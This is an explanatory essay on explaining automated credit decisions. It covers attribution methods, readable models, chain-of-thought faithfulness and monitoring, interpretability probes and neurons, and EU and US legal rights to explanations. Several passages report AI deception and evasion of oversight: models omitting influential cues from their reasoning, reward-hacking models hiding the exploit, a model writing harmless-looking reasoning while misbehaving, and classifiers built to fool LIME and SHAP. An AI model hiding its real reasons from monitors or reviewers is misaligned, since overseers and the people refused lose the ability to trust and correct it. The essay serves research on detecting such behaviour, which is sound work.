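The answer depends heavily on how d measures distance. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio, the share of income spent on repayments, is 45%, and the score would reach 0.50 if either the ratio fell to 37% or the applicant had one missed payment instead of two. In raw units, the changes are 8 and 1, so the software would choose the change in missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies between people. If that is 10 percentage points for the debt ratio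 and 1 for missed payments, the distances become 0.8 and 1, and the software would choose the change in debt ratio.

They recommend offering several counterfactuals, and here the applicant could use both. The one about debt gives the applicant a goal. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, but if one of the two missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the credit file would be enough to get the loan.

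Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With a poorly chosen distance measure, some counterfactuals required impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, the counterfactuals left earlier grades unchanged but altered the exam scores and, for black students only, also changed their race to white. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

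A counterfactual describes how the model would respond to different inputs, so acting on it may not change the decision. An applicant who clears a debt by emptying a savings account may lower another feature the model uses. By the time the applicant reapplies, the lender may also have retrained the model or raised the threshold.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods of explaining the same prediction often give different reasons for it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. One recalled a loan denial in which one method treated a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of denial and another treated it as a factor against.

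The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One of the models was a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of German loan applicants, which had 20 features. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but two methods that rank single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

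Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Several of the six measure how the output reacts to a tiny change in a feature, whereas SHAP measures the difference from a baseline. But a loan officer who sees a list of reasons on a screen will not know which of these was measured, and specialists struggle too. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

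*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would reduce some of the confusion for users, though two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Models built to look fair

LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered applications that often look unlike those of real people. A dishonest provider can exploit this by building a model that treats the two differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German borrowers. They report that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models.

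An auditor with access to the lender's audit trail can use a simpler method and compare refusal rates between groups. A model of this kind has to discriminate against real applicants to serve its purpose, so the comparison would reveal a pattern that the explanations hide.

### Explanations that ignore the model

For images, an attribution is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the prediction. People tend to trust a map that highlights the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all.

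The first test replaces the model's learned values with random numbers, one layer at a time. If a map describes the model, it should then become unrecognisable. The second test trains a new model on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares the new model's maps with the original's.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised the whole network. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that compares an image with a baseline, was harder to judge. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. Some of the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model.

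*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passes in the paper's modified version, which uses images that contain several objects. Failing one version of the test is therefore not conclusive, and neither is passing, since a map can change along with the model and still describe it badly. Researchers still use the test on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for an image model built to be readable.

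### What attributions cannot reveal

Suppose a model uses only the debt ratio, gives applicants an average score of 0.60, and gives an applicant with a 45% ratio a score of 0.38. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference between those scores must assign debt −0.22, because the model uses no other feature. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily as debt falls. In another, the score drops to 0.35 at a ratio of 42% and recovers at lower ratios. If both versions have the same average and give this applicant the same score, the attribution is also the same, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether cutting the ratio from 45% to 42% will help.

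Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are "complete", meaning that the attributions sum to the difference from the baseline, and "linear", meaning that if a model merely adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends on its own effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

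- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behavior near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models where the score would rise, and specificity is the guaranteed rate for models where it would fall. The theorem states that specificity can be no higher than 1 minus sensitivity. If a user is guaranteed to recognise 80% of the rising cases, the guarantee for the falling cases can be no higher than 20%, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin.

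Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but models that only add up straight-line effects do not, and SHAP gives the right answer for them. The theorem as stated does not cover the lender's decision trees, because their scores change in steps, but a dip made of steps would cause the same problem.

The theorem is about guarantees, so attributions could still work well on typical models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including credit approvals) and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the model reacted to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every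 method was close to guessing.

Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether a debt ratio of 42% would help, the lender can enter 42% and run the model. Broader questions take more runs. By their calculation, if a model's output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which it is sensitive to small changes in ten features. Counterfactual explanations have an advantage here because anyone with access to the model can check one with a single run.

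In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) extend the critique to what happens when a provider retrains its model. They prove that if two features are closely correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning it never leaves a tie. For example, income and the debt ratio carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce an equally good model that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it can't be stable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

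The study found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In the worst case, changing the random seed reverses the order of two features half the time. The lender's provider used seed 17. With seed 18, the same data might have produced an equally accurate model but a different main reason for refusing the same person.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where no feature is clearly ahead. They calculate that this brings reversals below 1%. However, the lender used only one model to refuse the loan, and the average may not accurately describe that model or any of the others. The lender could fix this by basing its decisions on the average score of all 25 models, since the Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values.

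### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more radical conclusion. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should not use black boxes for such decisions if they can avoid it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model.
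2. In high-stakes decisions, people need to rely on the explanation in each case, combine it with facts the model lacks, and find mistakes.
3. A model simple enough to read is its own explanation, so it cannot be unfaithful.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
5. Organisations should therefore use the readable model.

Rudin supports the first two premises with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that an approximation can match a model's outputs while using different features. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may not use race directly. The tool also requires more than 130 inputs per defendant. If staff mistype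 1% of inputs, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, and few people would notice an error when they cannot follow how the score was calculated.

The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because an explanation can be partial without being false. "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have received the loan" is exactly true of the model but omits almost everything else about it. Rudin answers that people still cannot use a counterfactual like this to weigh information the model lacks. If the loan officer knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, the counterfactual does not help the officer judge how much that should count.

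Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. For tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications, Rudin's evidence is good, though none of it is later than 2019. A list of three rules predicted reoffending in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model.

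There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. A dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger that group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The same abundance of good models makes rankings change when a provider retrains.

By contrast, Lundberg and Lee argue that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Even a small difference can matter to a lender that decides 5,000 applications a day, since one percentage point of accuracy is 50 decisions. But the comparison has to include what people can fix once they understand the model. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

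The premise is harder to defend for images. Rudin's main example is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts it has learned, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the black boxes it was built from. A user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted, but not why it rated two throats as similar, because the comparison takes place inside a neural network. Rudin offers no comparable example for text, such as the payslips that the lender's language model checks.

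Readable models can take more computing effort and expertise to build, and a vendor may struggle to charge for three short rules. Such models do not guarantee better oversight either. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

Rudin proposes barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This weaker rule seems easy to justify for lending, because it settles which model is more accurate on the lender's own data, and the burden would be small compared with the harm of a bad model.

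### Finding faults

The most convincing use of post-hoc explanations has been to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations that highlighted the background, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

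Another of their models classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. Its accuracy was 57% on web pages from elsewhere. A version trained without many of these clues did worse on the original test (89%) but better on the new pages (69%). People with no training in machine learning could also improve the model by marking words that looked irrelevant, which took each person less than four minutes a round.

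Explanations suit this work because a developer can verify what they suggest. If SHAP attributes much of a refusal to the day of the week the person applied, the provider can remove that feature, retrain the model and see what changes. A false alarm wastes some time. An explanation that looks reasonable is much less informative, because a model built to deceive can also produce one, as can a saliency map that merely traces outlines. The lender could run SHAP on a few hundred refusals each month to look for strange reasons, and use tests of accuracy and error rates by group to decide whether the model is fit for use.

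## What language models reveal about their own reasoning

Suppose the lender replaces model 3.2 with a language model that reads the applicant's file, decides, and writes the refusal letter. The letter gives two reasons, the high debt ratio and the missed payments. The lender no longer needs separate software like LIME or SHAP to produce reasons, and anyone can read them. Many language models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the answer.

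The reasons in the letter are plausible, since the applicant's file shows two missed payments and many lenders would refuse a loan because of them. But if the model would have approved the same file with a different postcode, the letter misdescribes the decision, even though every fact in it is correct. The reasons are faithful only if the debt and the missed payments actually led the model to refuse.

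### Conditions for faithfulness

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Applied to the loan, they are:

- **Causal relevance:** each step affects the result. If someone edits the reasoning to read "no missed payments" and the model still refuses, that step made no difference.
- **Causal dependence:** the decision results from the reasoning. The model did not settle on a refusal first and then write a case for it.
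- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every important cause, such as the postcode.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow the relevant standards, including those of arithmetic and law.

They call the four jointly necessary but concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and still describe that reasoning accurately.

One reason for unfaithful text is that a language model does many calculations in parallel but writes one word after another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model partly relied on memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked for its method, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

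### The hint test

Nobody can read a large model's calculations directly, so researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

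The lender could take 200 invented applications that the model approves and add a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model then refuses 40 of them and its reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. The lender should also rerun the 200 applications without the note. If the model refuses six of them, chance probably explains about six of the 40 refusals, and in those cases the reasoning correctly omits the note.

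Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They showed the models example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models then often chose that letter for new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. They add that the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

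Developers train newer models to write much longer reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of these reasoning models six types of cue. When a cue changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly.

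How often the models' reasoning acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the type of cue. It did so in 79.4% of cases when the cue was described as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The manager's note resembles the professor's opinion, so the lender should not expect the reasoning to mention it reliably.

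These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in another that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's result to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on how researchers count acknowledgments. For the professor's opinion, a method that began by searching for key phrases gave 97.3%, while an AI judge used to assess whether the reasoning depended on the cue gave 53.9%. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but often did not present the opinion as a reason for their answer.

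Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the cue, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a brief reply would omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, the lender should store the chain of thought if the provider makes it available, because the letter may leave out an influence that the chain mentions.

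### When the reasoning omits a cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. Any short account of a large calculation has to leave things out. A cue can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, the manager's note might lead the model to write that the applicant's income looks unstable, and that sentence might then lead to the refusal. The reasoning would omit the note but still be part of how the model reached its decision.

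To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting, in 60%. The models had therefore been using some of the reasoning that the hint test classed as unfaithful.

They also sampled many chains of reasoning for each question. If the models omitted the cue only for brevity, some samples should mention it. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's opinion rose to nearly 90% for the small model Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the cue was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares, so brevity does not explain those omissions well.

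The 90% figure should not reassure an applicant, because the lender runs the model only once. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The chance that the applicant's single chain omits the cue is still 87%.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same question. This reasoning was almost as similar as the reasoning they wrote when they reached the same answer, and only GPT-4o's clearly changed with its answer. Similar texts can still differ in an important way, for example if one says "stable" where the other says "unstable". But if the lender's model approves and refuses the same file with nearly identical reasoning, the loan officer cannot treat that reasoning as an explanation of either decision.

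How much a model uses its written steps also varies with the situation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even when the model already agreed with the cue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that a task's difficulty affects whether the reasoning influences the answer. A model may be able to refuse an obviously weak application without using its written reasoning, but an agent that has to carry a figure from one payslip through 200 further steps is more likely to depend on what it wrote down.

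Barez and colleagues therefore treat some failures as worse than others. Reasoning that leaves out a shortcut can still be useful if someone checks it. If the model makes an arithmetic error in its reasoning and corrects it in the answer without saying so, a careful reader can spot the inconsistency. They call the reasoning actively misleading when a bias decided the answer but the text gives a different reason. This is the most serious risk for the lender, because a refusal based on postcode would come with plausible reasons about debt.

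### Reasoning that is informative enough to expose a problem

A chain of thought can be useful evidence without being faithful. If a lender's model writes "this postcode has high default rates" in an otherwise muddled argument, a reviewer learns that the lender needs to investigate. The chain of thought only has to contain enough information to detect a particular problem, not a complete account of the decision. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues call this property monitorability and propose three kinds of test for it: intervention, process and outcome-property.

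An intervention test resembles the hint test. The lender could add the manager's note to some files and ask a human or AI to read the model's reasoning and identify the files where the note changed the decision. The question in a process test might be whether the model calculated the debt ratio or copied it from a form. In an outcome-property test, it might be whether the letter contains an invented fact.

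The researchers' score, for which they published code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), is called g-mean². The g-mean is the geometric mean of two rates, so its square is their product:

g-mean² = share of problem cases flagged × share of harmless cases cleared

A reader who flags 80% of the problem cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. One who flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

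OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. However, a good result for one model may not hold for the next. In 2026 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's technical report on its later model Astra, says that reading Astra's reasoning was substantially less effective than reading that of Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra could do more without writing any reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. A lender that relies on chains of thought should therefore repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model.

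Anthropic's 2025 study also found that the reasoning text was of little use when training rewarded models for exploiting cues. The models learned to exploit the cues more often but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, as Young reports.

### Training that grades the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often another language model. If it can see the chain of thought, training may reward reasoning that looks good, whether or not it describes what the model is doing. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite, a model trained this way learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

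OpenAI had a policy against grading its models' reasoning, but it disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally done so while training several released models. An automated system found the mistake in records of past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

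Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence after Redwood saw an early draft. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It had also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but had not done so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

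The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining concern is rare behavior that these measurements would miss. If a model revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, which made up 1.5% of all attempts, and the grader penalised it only then, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million. Training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop revealing the goal, without lowering its general monitorability score. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, with perhaps a 3% chance, that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

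Redwood Research adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. Developers can also damage the reasoning without grading it. A model trained on another model's text may reproduce its patterns, and rewards for final answers can change the reasoning.

The lender could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If it adapts the model by rewarding reasoning that its compliance staff like, the text may become more agreeable while the decisions stay the same. The lender should leave the reasoning out of the training score and repeat the hint test after any further training.

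### Probes

Another approach is to measure what happens inside the model while it works. A neural network consists of many units called neurons, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. A probe is a simple detector trained to recognise a concept from these activations.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers give the network many texts about cats and average its activations, which might come to 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction. To check a new text, the researchers multiply each of its activations by the corresponding number and add the results. Activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 give 0.72 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.825, a strong match. Activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.15.

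The lender could train a probe in the same way to detect whether the model represents an applicant's neighbourhood as poor. But a positive result would show only that the information is present, not that the model used it to refuse the loan. To test whether it did, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, although a clumsy edit can disturb something else. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the information didn't matter because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may have switched to a backup route that does the same job.

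### What individual neurons can explain

A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Researchers want to identify what every part of a network does, but many neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model to break the network's activity into clearer pieces.

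In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. On a second look, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

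Other studies support part of the argument. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a description, an AI judge could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is easy to describe.

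Press reports compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that these figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the older model, GPT-2 XL, for both dates. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons. That is still a large improvement, though much of it comes from better tools.

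Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...* He also objects that neurons act in combination, so knowing what each one does may not explain what they do together. In the loan example, neurons for "rented home" and "recent move" could each be easy to understand, while the refusal depends on how dozens of later neurons combine them.

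The number of neurons involved is a further obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. At the higher figure, a loan file of 2,000 tokens involves 572 million activations, too many for a loan officer to read even with a perfect description of every neuron.

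Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the neurons that matter to a particular behavior, described in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. Nobody has shown that a credit decision, which draws on an applicant's whole file, can be traced to so few neurons.

If the lender already suspects the postcode, it can change the postcode and run the model again, which takes less work than examining neurons and requires no access to the model's internals. Neurons could be more useful when nobody knows what to suspect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately altered. An auditor of the lender's model might find that neurons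 for a particular nationality are unusually active in refused cases, and then test that suspicion by changing the files. With a hosted model, the auditor would need the provider's cooperation, because the lender sees only the text that the model returns.

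## The explanation owed to the person affected

After a refusal, an applicant can correct a wrong fact, point out something the lender overlooked, ask a person to reconsider, or change their finances and apply again. An explanation is sufficient if it lets the applicant take these steps, none of which requires knowing how the 400 decision trees in model 3.2 work.

### When a score counts as a decision

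Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

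A German case tested whether companies could avoid these duties by splitting the work between them. A woman known as OQ could not get a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The bank could not have explained the score either, because banks generally do not know how the bureau calculated the scores they buy.

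The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

The lender in the running example calculates the score itself, and a loan officer confirms each refusal. Under the judgment's reasoning, how the officers review refusals matters, although the judgment does not settle how much human review takes such a decision outside Article 22. If the audit trail shows that they confirmed 995 of the last 1,000 proposed refusals, in about 40 seconds each and without seeing the credit file, the lender will struggle to argue that the score did not determine the result. A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence that it did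 if the officers studied each file, since careful reviewers may often agree with a good model.

### The procedure "actually applied"

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

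In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A refusal letter that gives debt as the reason when the postcode decided the case would fail this test. The Court added that if Dun & Bradstreet had used a different result from the one it showed CK, it had to explain the difference.

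According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result.

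The lender can therefore probably meet this standard without examining the model's internals. It needs the saved inputs and the ability to run model 3.2 on altered versions of the application. Attributions are a riskier basis for the explanation because they can change with the baseline or the training seed.

The applicant still has no easy way to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so she could test the company's account for consistency. The Court of Justice did not adopt this recommendation. CK had reason to be suspicious only because the information she received contradicted the refusal. She might not have noticed a false explanation that was more consistent with it.

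The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A regulator could then inspect all 400 trees while the applicant received only the counterfactuals. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR.

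### Article 86 and the changes of 2026

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, including credit scoring. The decision must be significant, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that this includes decisions involving a human. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it would help most when an officer's review is thorough enough to take the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

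It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists no change to Article 86 among the main amendments. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right appears to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect before then.

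Applicants refused by model 3.2 may never get the right, because the high-risk rules exempt older systems unless their design changes significantly. The GDPR has no such exemption, so it is the more dependable source of rights for now.

The GDPR may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft by the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22. The current rights remain in force, because negotiations will begin only after the European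 Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

The member states want to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. Applicants have to request the explanation under Article 15, so a broad definition of "excessive" could weaken their right to it without any change to Article 22.

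### American reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give the reasons or explain how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so lenders cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Regulation B expressly rules out "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a sufficient reason.

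American applicants are entitled to less in other respects. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

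For credit scores, the commentary allows the lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or just above the threshold. The choice of average can change which reason comes first, as the earlier calculation with two baselines showed. In a model with dozens of features, it can also change which reasons appear in the notice at all.

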